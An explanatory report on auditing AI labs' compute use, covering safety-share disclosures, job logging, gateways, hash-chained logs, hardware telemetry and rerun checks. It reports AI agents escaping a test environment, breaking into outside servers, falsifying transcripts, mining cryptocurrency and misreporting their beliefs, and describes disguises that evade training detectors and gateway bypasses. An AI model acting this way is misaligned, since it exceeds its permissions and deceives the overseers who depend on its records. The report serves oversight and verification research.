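Their illustration of such a disclosure assigns 64 percent of a company's compute to capability research, 19 percent to customers, 4 percent to programs that screen for misuse, and 4 percent to research with minimal effects on capabilities. A further 2 percent serves customers but feeds back into training, and 7 percent is idle. The idle share is almost twice the share for research with minimal effects on capabilities. A company that estimated its idle time by subtraction, as the lab did with its 552 hours, could hide more compute in that category than it spends on safety.

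The proposal relies on penalties as well as measurement. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, and later move it into financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect chief executives would then check the numbers more carefully to avoid signing a false statement. They still worry about dishonest executives, conspiracies hidden from leadership, and two kinds of evasion that need no explicit lie, which are running research on another company's chips and filing capability work under a harmless category.

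This plan needs an auditor because publishing a claim does little by itself to make it checkable. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI model developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21 percent of them using the information released alongside.

### Anthropic's week in July

No company has yet published a disclosure of the kind that Dean and Larsen describe, but Anthropic has come closest. Its snapshot of September 17, 2026, covers the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20. Anthropic chose to report compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

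About 6 percent of the research compute went to safety. News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家's account is probably more reliable, since it is more detailed and appeared the day after the snapshot.

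If IT之家's reading is correct, AI-driven research spent 12 percent of its compute on safety, twice the 6 percent share for Anthropic's research overall. AI-driven work could then have used at most half of the research compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent that safety received in total. If EconoTimes' reading is correct, AI-driven work used about an eighth of the research compute, and we can't tell from the figure how much of that went to safety.

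Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, but the estimate is based on tasks rather than GPU-hours, so it doesn't show how compute was used. IT之家 reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. A task in such a sample might be a short analysis or a training run on thousands of chips.

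Anthropic used a strict definition of safety work in its compute figures. It excluded work that advanced both safety and capabilities, and it excluded the compute for classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for misuse. The company therefore considers 6 percent a conservative estimate. It adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training leading models, so the share is a poor measure of total effort.

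Both caveats are fair. Anthropic's rule could exclude all 10,752 GPU-hours of the running example from the safety share, because honesty training can also make a model more capable. A company could therefore report a low safety share while doing a good deal of safety research. A high share would be more informative, if the company applied the rule honestly.

Measuring only a single week adds another uncertainty. Suppose safety uses 6 units of compute out of 100, and the company then starts a large training run that needs another 50. The safety share falls to 4 percent, even though safety still uses 6 units. Data from a series of weeks would be much more useful, and Anthropic has said that it hopes to continue publishing the data.

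### What the stock market filing adds

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement, which a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) calls the filing the first largely audited look into the finances of a leading AI company. False statements in such a filing can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so it is close to the kind of channel Dean and Larsen want.

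*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. If two-thirds went to research and the July figure of 6 percent held for the whole period, safety research would have cost about $360 million. Both conditions are guesses, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the scale.

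A financial auditor can confirm the $8.9 billion from invoices, but the split by use is harder to confirm because the invoice for a rented chip is the same whichever job ran on it. In the passages that Gan cites, Anthropic also states that demand for its single pool of compute has historically exceeded capacity. Another team is therefore waiting for every hour given to safety, and an auditor can tell which team used it only from the job records.

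Strauss and O'Reilly object that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, and that by early November it had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. With that information, an outside analyst could at least compare the company's stated capacity with what it had rented, as Epoch AI tried to do from press reports.

### Whether an audit could confirm a share of 6 percent

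Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. They also say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

Their summary of the estimate does not specify what the 6 percent is a percentage of. The disclosures divide up all of a company's compute, so the most natural reading is 6 percent of the total, which means that up to 6 points could be missing or in the wrong category. The alternative is that each published share is accurate to within 6 percent of its own value. The two readings lead to very different conclusions about a small share:

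| Published share of all compute | True share if the error is 6 points | True share if the error is 6 percent of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent (research outside capabilities in Dean and Larsen's illustration) | 0 to 10 percent | 3.8 to 4.2 percent |
| 20 percent (OpenAI's pledge, on its broadest reading) | 14 to 26 percent | 18.8 to 21.2 percent |
| 25 percent (the AI Futures Project's eventual minimum) | 19 to 31 percent | 23.5 to 26.5 percent |

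Anthropic's safety share, 6 percent of research compute, belongs in the first row. If research takes about two-thirds of all compute, safety gets about 4 percent of the total. On the natural reading of the error, an audit could not distinguish that share from no safety research at all. The same is true on a third possible reading, in which the error is 6 percent of research compute and so as large as the safety share.

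This error does less damage to Dean and Larsen's own purpose, which is to limit capability research. If a company reports 64 percent for capabilities and the true figure is 70, the public still has roughly the right picture. But the same error is serious when the share is low. Dean and Larsen consider a cap of 15 percent on capability research, and a company that reported 15 percent while hiding another 6 points would exceed the cap by two-fifths.

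An auditor who cares about the safety share can do better by examining the safety jobs directly than by measuring everything and hoping that the errors are small. Suppose the company reports that 4 percent of its compute went to safety, and the auditor samples 100 GPU-hours at random from that category and finds that all of them belong to real safety research jobs. The auditor can then be about 95 percent confident that less than 3 percent of the category is misfiled, so at least 3.88 percent of the reported compute went to safety. If the company also had hidden chips that added 6 percent to its declared compute, the share would fall only to about 3.7 percent.

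This method works because an auditor can confirm that at least a certain amount of compute went to safety by checking the safety jobs alone, whereas confirming a maximum for capabilities requires searching all the other jobs. The auditor must also be able to recognize safety research, which counting GPU-hours does not help with. *EconoTimes* reports that one use Anthropic discusses for its measurements is reserving a share for safety work, which would set a minimum and so be the easier kind of claim to verify.

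Company-wide shares are of little use for checking a particular group of agents. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly argues that checks on aggregate figures, such as the split between training models and running them, would probably not be enough for agreements between rival countries such as the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In a company with exactly a million, the 32-chip project would use 1/31,250 of the capacity, and an error of 6 percent of the total would equal 1,875 such projects.

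## Logging each job and the agent that started it

The compute ledger lists all 10,200 allocated GPU-hours as assigned work because every job ran under the project's name. The name is weak evidence of what a job did, since an agent can launch any job under it. Verifying that the hours went to assigned work requires a fuller record of each job.

### The record for one job

Dean and Larsen list what a company should log for each type of work. For a research job, this is the owner, the type of chip, the time window, the code and the datasets, along with pointers to the agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started. For inference (running a trained model to get answers), the company logs the access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also keeps the full text unless it has agreed not to.

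A lab that checks its own agents should also record which approved experiment each job belongs to, along with hashes of the job's code and data. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, and it changes if anyone edits even one character of the file. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, the entry for a job of 96,000 GPU-hours lists its code only as "train.py". An agent could rewrite the whole program and keep that file name, but the new file's hash would differ from the original's.

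For one of the 12 long comparison runs in the running example, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | 0147 |
| Owner | The project's lead researcher |
| Launching agent | Agent 3, using its own key |
| Parent job | None (the agent requested this job directly) |
| Child jobs | 0153, a test of the trained model on 8 chips for 4 hours |
| Approved experiment | Long comparison, method B, run 2 of 3 |
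| Code fingerprint | 9c41…e07b |
| Data fingerprint | 5d20…a3f8, the first permitted collection of conversations |
| Starting model | The first permitted model, fingerprint 71be…0c94 |
| Chips | 16 H100s, listed by serial number |
| Time window | Day 6, 09:00, to day 7, 09:00 |
| Compute allocated | 384 GPU-hours |
| Inference tokens | 6 million, which agent 3 used to prepare the job and read its results |

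The serial numbers and the time window let the lab match this job to the hardware readings. The owner is a person because someone has to answer questions after the agent's session ends.

A record such as "agent 3 launched a job" would be almost useless because it omits the code, data and model, which determine what a training job does. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds the same weakness in a draft internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft's minimum fields for an agent's audit record include the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

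### Why the agent must not write its own log

An agent that writes its own log can leave out a job or describe it falsely. It can also crash before it writes anything, so even an honest agent's log may have gaps.

Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in a chat window. The server that issues approvals has no record of approving it, but the mail system's record shows that the email was sent. An auditor who had only the agent's log could have concluded that the firm had kept its promise.

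Agents have also falsified real records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. In some places, the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, which gave them a motive to falsify them.

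OpenAI writes in its own technical report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different records. If both are right, the agents could falsify some records of their work but not the logs OpenAI relied on, and a lab should keep its job records where agents likewise cannot falsify them.

### A gateway between the agents and the chips

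The lab can log jobs without relying on the agents by putting a gateway between them and the cluster. The gateway is a program on a separate machine that receives every request for compute, decides whether to allow it, and logs it.

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. The system's agents turned 1,000 research papers into test environments for other agents, launching 239,506 jobs with no human in the loop. A component called Nexus controls access to the pool of machines, called Hive. A job goes through the following steps.

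1. The agent ends its turn by writing a short file that requests a job and gives the number of chips. It has no means of launching the job itself.
2. The system checks the format of the request and returns a malformed one to the agent.
3. Nexus compares the request with the project's remaining GPU-hours, the number of chips the project may hold at once, the kinds of machine it may use, and the limits on memory and running time. It then rejects the request or forwards it to Hive.
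4. Hive runs the job on any free machine. The agent does not choose which one.
5. During a long job, Nexus saves the latest output at set intervals and wakes the agent, which can cancel a run that is clearly failing. If the agent does not answer, the job continues.
6. Hive records the job's status, timing, use of resources and exit code. Nexus matches this record to the original request, releases the chips and charges the hours to the project's budget.

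If agent 3 asked for 16 chips for 24 hours when the project had only 300 GPU-hours left, such a gateway would reject the request before any chip started. But Nexus does not check what the job is for, so an agent could still spend its whole allowance on an unrelated one. The lab should have the gateway also check that each request names an approved experiment and that the fingerprints of the model and data are on the permitted list. Because every request passes through the gateway, it can also add up small changes to the plan and block further ones once the total reaches the limit of 1,000 GPU-hours.

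The ledger has to count failed runs, so the budget that Nexus keeps cannot replace it. When a machine fails in the middle of a job, Hive restarts the job from the beginning on another machine, and Nexus does not deduct the lost work from the project's budget. That is fair to the agent, but it leaves those hours out of the budget. The lab can recover them from Hive, which records interrupted attempts as well as completed ones.

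A gateway is also useless if agents can get around it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps passwords and access keys off the agent's machine. The agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway uses the key only after approving the request. In tests with two agent programs that kept their own built-in tools alongside the gateway, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. An agent that can log in to a GPU machine directly can bypass the gateway in the same way.

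Kodathala also tested 15 language models on eight attacks designed to trick them into unauthorized actions. On their own, the fully evaluated models refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds longer. Kodathala built the gateway and wrote the attack scenarios, so others might find attacks that get through. The short delay is plausible, because the gateway only looks up a few rules. Wrongly refusing legitimate requests is a more serious problem. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven harmful actions that the agents attempted, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

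### Chained fingerprints

The lab also needs to know whether anyone has edited the log since the gateway wrote it. The usual method is to include in each record's fingerprint the fingerprint of the record before it:

fingerprint of record *n* = H(record *n*, fingerprint of record *n* − 1)

Each record's fingerprint is computed from its contents and the previous record's fingerprint. Suppose someone changes record 47 so that a job that used 768 GPU-hours appears to have used 48. The fingerprint of record 47 no longer matches its contents. If the editor replaces that fingerprint, the fingerprint of record 48 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

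Someone who controls the gateway's machine could recalculate the whole chain. As Kodathala points out, the lab can detect such a rewrite only if it keeps the latest fingerprint somewhere else. It might send that fingerprint to the security team's storage every hour, for a total of 336 short strings over the 14 days. An intruder could then alter records from the past hour unnoticed, but not older ones. The lab could also use the stored strings to detect the deletion of the last ten records, even though the shortened chain would still be consistent.

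The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and describes how Crosby and Wallach later arranged the fingerprints in a tree. In a tree, the work needed to prove that a record belongs to the log grows only with the logarithm of the log's length. For a million records, an auditor would need about 20 fingerprints instead of the entire log, so a company could let the auditor verify one safety job without handing over the records of all its other work.

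Chaining doesn't show whether a job was left out of the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a chained log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. To find missing jobs, the lab has to compare the log with a record from another source, such as the hardware readings.

### Compute that is easy to miss

A log can easily miss the agents' own inference because that inference often runs on different machines from the experiments. In Lu and colleagues' project, the experiments took 2,286 GPU-hours, while the agents read 51 billion tokens and wrote 231 million. A model performs about two calculations per parameter for each token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, on chips running at 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, reading the 51 billion tokens would take roughly 3,600 GPU-hours, more than all the experiments.

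The true figure was probably much lower. On average, the agents read about 54,000 tokens per turn and wrote about 240. Most of what they read was presumably text they had already read, and servers can store earlier calculations to avoid repeating them. The inference record should therefore count new, reread and written tokens separately. It should also name the agent and the jobs it launched, as Dean and Larsen recommend for internal inference.

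Jobs that start other jobs can hide much more compute. Suppose agent 3 launches a job that starts each of the 20 pilot runs when chips become free. This managing job uses a few GPU-hours and the pilot runs use 960. If the records of the pilot runs lack a pointer to their parent, the lab can't tell which agent is responsible for nearly a tenth of the allocated compute. With the pointer, a reviewer can trace each run to the managing job, then to agent 3, then to the approved request. Every job in the chain needs the pointer, because if one is missing, the jobs below it can't be traced to an agent either.

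Shared accounts cause the same confusion even when the log is complete. Before the July incident, OpenAI deliberately gave many research workloads the same credential (a password or digital key) for an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents used it to leave files with messages for each other, which required no break-in. A request made with a shared credential shows that some workload contacted the server, but not which one. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in early July. A lab can avoid the problem by giving each agent its own credential and canceling it when the session ends.

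Jobs on outside services are harder to log because the lab's scheduler does not record programs that run on someone else's computers. During the incident, OpenAI's agents ran programs on servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A lab can send all outgoing traffic through the gateway, log where it goes and how much data it carries, and compare the logs with the bills. The logs show which agent contacted a service, but not how many GPU-hours it used.

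### Tracing the 10,200 hours

With these records, the lab can trace 9,600 of the 10,200 GPU-hours allocated in the example to their origin. Of those, 9,056 went to the planned experiments and 544 to repeats of approved runs. The other 600 GPU-hours, or 5.9 percent of the total, went to jobs that the ledger had listed as failures and repeats. The scheduler recorded these jobs under the project's name, but the gateway has no request for them, and the field for the parent job is empty.

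Under Zhao's method, an auditor who tests a claim that every action followed a rule can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation, and supported if they cover every action and show that each one followed the rule. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. If the violation is that something is absent, such as an approval, the auditor can establish it only if the log that should contain the approval is complete.

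Whether the claim that every job served an approved experiment holds therefore depends on how the lab wrote its rule. If each job needs its own approval and the gateway's log is complete, the 600 GPU-hours contradict the claim. If jobs inherit approval from the job that started them, the claim can't be settled until someone identifies the parent jobs. In both cases, the lab can already report that it traced 94 percent of the allocated compute, and the people who follow up discrepancies can look into the rest.

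### Agents that used resources outside their task

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the training of Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes two things the model did that its tasks did not require. It used some of its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, and it opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access.

The firewall first reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. They then found in the model's logs that it had started the actions. A job log alone would probably have looked normal, because the mining ran on GPUs that the team had already set aside for training. The comparison also required the firewall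 and training system clocks to agree, so a lab should synchronize the clocks behind all its records.

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what its agents were doing. On June 27, a security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy activity knocked out the package server, and staff then found that someone had broken into it and gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7. The agents reached the internet the next day and later broke into Hugging Face's systems. On July 19, 22 days after the first useful record, another alert about unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions led to the full investigation.

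Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts. A wrong setting had left some cybersecurity tests connected to the internet, and Claude models had attacked other organizations' real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January, in that set.

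It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Keeping the transcripts made this search possible, but for months nobody had checked the ones that recorded the incidents. A lab that waits for a reason to search may find a diverted job long after the project has ended.

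### Why the log cannot establish a motive

A complete log can prove that agent 3 ran a certain program on certain chips, but not why. If one of the untraced jobs turns out to have trained a model on unapproved data, the log would be the same whether the agent misread the assignment, helped a colleague who asked, or pursued some aim of its own.

The agent's stated reasons do not settle the matter either. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had rerun parts of the most worrying case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly continued the attack, stopping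 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Measurements of the model's internal activity also "weakly suggested" that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state. Anthropic had the full transcript throughout but needed new experiments to see that its first reading was wrong.

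## Checking that a job did what its label says

The records tie 9,600 GPU-hours in the running example to approved experiments. But a job from a known agent with an approved label can still do something other than what the label describes. To test the labels, the lab can compare the hardware readings with the kind of work each label describes. It can also compare the job's code, data and saved models with the approved experiment, or rerun part of the job. Each successive test takes more resources but can catch things the earlier ones miss.

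### Comparing the hardware readings with the label

Training a model puts a different load on a chip than running it does. To answer a question, the chip runs the text through the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. In training, the chip must also calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step, and then update the weights. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy per token.

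*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that recognizes training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, and it wrongly reported training in 3.06 percent of cases where there was none.

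In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Their classifier used five seconds of current measurements to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. Weight updates were the clearest sign of training, because the chip's power draw dips while it waits for memory.

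Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when readings are continuous. The plan for the 32 chips includes 1,184 GPU-hours of model tests, which should involve no training. That is about 142,000 half-minute readings, so an error rate of 3.06 percent would produce more than 4,300 false alarms. The lab should therefore judge whole jobs, or at least require several suspicious readings in a row.

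Accuracy also falls when someone disguises the training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip or mixing training with inference. When they let the evader study the classifier's inner workings, up to 94 percent of the training escaped detection. After they retrained the classifier on other disguises of this kind, it caught 43 to 87 percent of those it had not seen. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6 percent detected.

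In both studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect trains only a small part of the model and scatters the brief updates among ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time after adding a rule to detect the dip in power. Their four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an agent that uses one has to divert more GPU-hours for the same training, which makes the diversion easier to notice in the ledger.

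### Flagging anything unlike the declared work

Both classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The permitted work was inference and idling on one H200, with a small model of 168 million parameters. The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

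The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still uncertain.

This approach suits a lab because the assignment already lists the permitted experiments. Its weak point is the reference recording. If the lab forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the alarm will sound almost constantly whenever that work runs, and someone will notice. But if an agent trains a model while the lab is recording, the check can miss later training without anyone noticing. In Kimpson's data, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide a training process that shared the chip with inference.

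The lab should therefore make the reference recordings itself, without giving the agents access, and spread them over several days. In a rough test, a check based on recordings from a single day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. The lab should also occasionally run its own disguised training job to see whether the check flags it. Kimpson found that ordinary training is too easy a test, because a partly blinded check can still flag it.

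Hardware readings can expose a job that is labelled as a model test but actually trains a model or mines cryptocurrency, as Alibaba's ROME did. They are much less useful for detecting a training run that uses the wrong data, which is the main risk in the example because training runs make up 7,872 of the 9,056 planned GPU-hours. The job labelled "deception training, run 14" really was a training run, but its data were programming problems. The chips perform the same multiplications on a programming problem as on a conversation of the same length, so the power draw should be almost identical. Kimpson's check could not even distinguish a run that kept its weight updates from one that discarded them all.

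### Matching the code, data and saved models

To catch run 14, the lab has to examine what the job computed. Each job's record contains fingerprints of its code, data and starting model. Software can compare the data fingerprint with the two permitted collections in a fraction of a second, so the lab can do this for every job. The code is harder to check because the agents write new programs throughout the project, so the lab can't approve their fingerprints in advance. A person or another AI model has to read the code and decide whether it carries out the approved experiment.

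A matching data fingerprint shows which file the job opened, but not which parts of it the job used. Suppose 6 percent of the permitted conversations are about programming, and the code for run 14 selects only those. Every fingerprint would still match. The lab can detect this by logging which examples the model receives at each step. Counting them by topic would show that almost all were about programming, when about 6 percent should have been.

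*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) recommends this kind of statistical comparison, along with inspecting the data with a trained model and tracing it to its source. It also describes a cruder trick, in which a "training" program overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in its data. To prevent this, the checker can require separate pieces of code for measuring the model's error, calculating changes to the weights and applying those changes. The checker then runs each piece in isolation and replaces the one that calculates the changes with a trusted version. Most of the remaining scrutiny can go to the code that runs the model and measures its error.

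Checkpoints provide further evidence. These are copies of the partly trained model that training programs save regularly so that a crashed run can resume. If the lab fingerprints each checkpoint, it can confirm that every stretch of training starts where the previous one ended, and that the last checkpoint is the model the agents handed in. Otherwise an agent could show the lab the record of one run and hand in the model from another. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a check against this that searches the training record for a digest of the final model and a fingerprint of the training method declared in advance.

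The lab should check every join between stretches of the record. Baker and colleagues point out that a record made by combining two runs may be wrong at only a few joins, which a random sample would probably miss.

A checkpoint can also contain traces of its training data. Models tend to memorize their most recent training examples, so a checkpoint from an honesty run should predict the run's latest conversations better than similar ones that were not in its training data. If it does not, the model may never have been trained on those conversations. Baker and colleagues think this test is promising but say researchers have tried it in only a few experiments.

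An agent might also split a diverted training run into many small jobs. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider cloud customers who do this to stay below a reporting threshold, with each job continuing from the last job's partly trained model. They argue that cloud companies could detect the pattern from customer identities, chip use and network traffic, but their argument depends on assumptions about what the companies can record.

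A lab can detect a split run more directly by comparing model fingerprints. If an agent cuts a run of 384 GPU-hours into 48 jobs, each job after the first starts from a model with the same fingerprint as the previous job's final model. An agent could break the match by changing a single weight between jobs, so the lab should also compare the weights themselves.

Most failed checks will have ordinary causes, so a lab that treated every rejected job as mislabelling would spend most of its time investigating bugs. *InfraRSI* (2026) reports automatic checks on 1,212 stored training executions, including whether protected files had changed and whether each update processed the right amount of data. The checks rejected 400 of them, 352 for problems in execution, 41 for numerical problems and 7 because they were impossible to verify. None of the 400 had altered a protected file.

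### Running part of a job again

Even if the code and data are approved, the job may not have run as recorded. An agent could train for a fifth of the planned steps and invent the rest of the record. To detect this, the lab loads a checkpoint, runs the recorded code on the recorded examples until the next checkpoint, and compares its result with the recorded one. This method, called proof-of-learning, dates from 2021, and Yonadav Shavit drew on it in a 2023 proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs.

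In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested re-execution on 1,620 training runs, some of which they had deliberately corrupted. Rerunning ten 50-step segments of each run caught every run in which they had tampered with the weight updates or corrupted the data.

It also caught most of the runs that were partly forged by copying statistics from real training. Detectors that used only the statistics were almost useless against these runs. Given one forged and one honest run, they rated the forged one more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model, so the detection rates may not carry over.

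A rerun can also show whether a job needed all the time it took. Suppose the log records 15 minutes for a segment that takes 9 minutes to rerun on the same chips. If the whole run was that slow, about 154 of its 384 GPU-hours are unaccounted for. The cause may be a slow network or a second program on the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation a power record allows. Kimpson writes that this limit drops sharply once the checker can rerun the declared work.

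A lab that reruns a job still has to read its code and data. If the record of run 14 includes the code that selects the programming conversations, the rerun will select the same conversations and reproduce the model. A successful rerun is evidence that the record is true, but the lab also has to compare the record with the assignment.

### Why identical runs give different numbers

An honest rerun often ends with slightly different weights because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and may add their results in whatever order they finish, because waiting for a fixed order would be slower. The resulting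 difference affects the next weight update and can grow over thousands of steps.

Baker and colleagues list other reasons that rerunning inference can give different results, most of which also apply to training. Programs use random numbers, different chips round differently, and in some models the answer to one question depends on which others the chip is processing at the same time. The lab can remove much of this variation by recording the random seeds, rerunning whole batches, and using the same chips and software.

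Exact agreement is also possible for matrix multiplications, which are the largest part of the work. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary processor to exactly reproduce these multiplications as performed by several generations of Nvidia GPUs, including the H100's generation. Ordinary processors are much slower at this, so the technique is best suited to checking short samples or settling disputes.

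Small differences in setup can cause larger discrepancies. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a rerun of an image-recognition system that matched 97.4 percent of the stored detections, short of the 99 percent the researchers had required in advance. The mismatches arose because the stored positions were shifted by half a pixel and because one run processed images singly and the other in batches. The overall performance curves differed by 0.00025 on average, within the tolerance of 0.002. The lab should decide before the rerun which numbers it will compare, or it may be tempted to choose the ones that agree.

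### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance that is too narrow rejects honest work, and one that is too wide lets forged work through. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error of a rerun as follows:

error = distance between the rerun's final weights and the recorded ones ÷ distance the weights moved during the rerun

An error of 0 means an exact match, and an error of 1 means that the recorded weights are off by the segment's entire movement, as happens when an agent records the same checkpoint at the start and the end without training. To set the tolerance, the checker reruns segments of its own honest training and multiplies the largest error by ten, with a small minimum for the result.

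For one type of image-recognition network, the resulting tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. A segment with an error of 0.58 passed at a tolerance of 0.65, even though the trainer had completed only 35 of its 50 steps. About 3 percent of the honest runs of this type failed. The three honest failures among the medium-sized networks disappeared when the researchers calibrated the tolerance on new runs, so a lab should use several honest runs to set the tolerance.

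The right tolerance also depends on the equipment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), in which a secure processor rechecks a GPU's training steps, sets a separate tolerance for each combination of hardware and software. It also adds up the deviations the processor accepts and stops the training if the total gets too large. Without this limit, an agent could change every step slightly and stay within the tolerance each time.

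### How many samples to draw

Rerunning everything would roughly double the project's compute use, so the lab has to take a sample. It should weight the draws by GPU-hours. Laid end to end, the jobs would form a line 9,600 GPU-hours long. The lab picks a random point on the line and checks the segment of the job at that point. A long comparison run covers 384 GPU-hours, or 4 percent of the line, and a pilot run covers 48, or half a percent. The long run is therefore eight times as likely to be picked, which is appropriate because mislabelling it would divert eight times as much compute. Splitting a job into pieces doesn't help an agent avoid a check, since the pieces cover the same length of line.

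The 600 untraced GPU-hours are not on this line because the lab should examine all of them. Suppose that 5 percent of the other 9,600, or 480 GPU-hours, are mislabelled. The chance of finding at least one mislabelled segment is

1 − (1 − *m* × *r*)ⁿ

where *m* is the mislabelled share, *r* is the chance that the check recognizes a mislabelled segment when it sees one, and *n* is the number of independent draws.

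| Mislabelled share | Chance of recognizing a mislabelled segment | Draws | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 100 percent | 30 | 78.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 100 percent | 59 | 95 percent |
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 59 | 77.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 119 | 95 percent |

The results of Nguyen and colleagues roughly fit this formula. When the trainer has forged 10 percent of a run's steps, the formula predicts that about 35 percent of such runs will pass a check of ten segments. Between 31 and 49 percent passed, depending on the type of network. The checker would need to draw 29 segments to catch 95 percent of these runs.

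The figure of 119 draws assumes that the check has an independent 50 percent chance of detecting mislabelling each time. If it always detects one kind and never detects another, more draws will not reveal the second kind. A reviewer who doesn't know that the code can filter the permitted conversations will miss the filter in every segment. Giving some of the segments to a different reviewer would be better than drawing more.

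Small mislabelled jobs are likely to go undetected, as they are in Dean and Larsen's random draws. A single mislabelled job of 40 GPU-hours has only about a 22 percent chance of appearing in 59 draws, yet it could corrupt the deception test.

If the agents' programs save a checkpoint every 15 minutes, rerunning a segment takes 2 to 8 GPU-hours, depending on the number of chips, and about 4.5 on average. The 59 draws would then take about 270 GPU-hours, slightly less than 3 percent of the GPU-hours used by the work they check, and 119 draws would take less than 6 percent.

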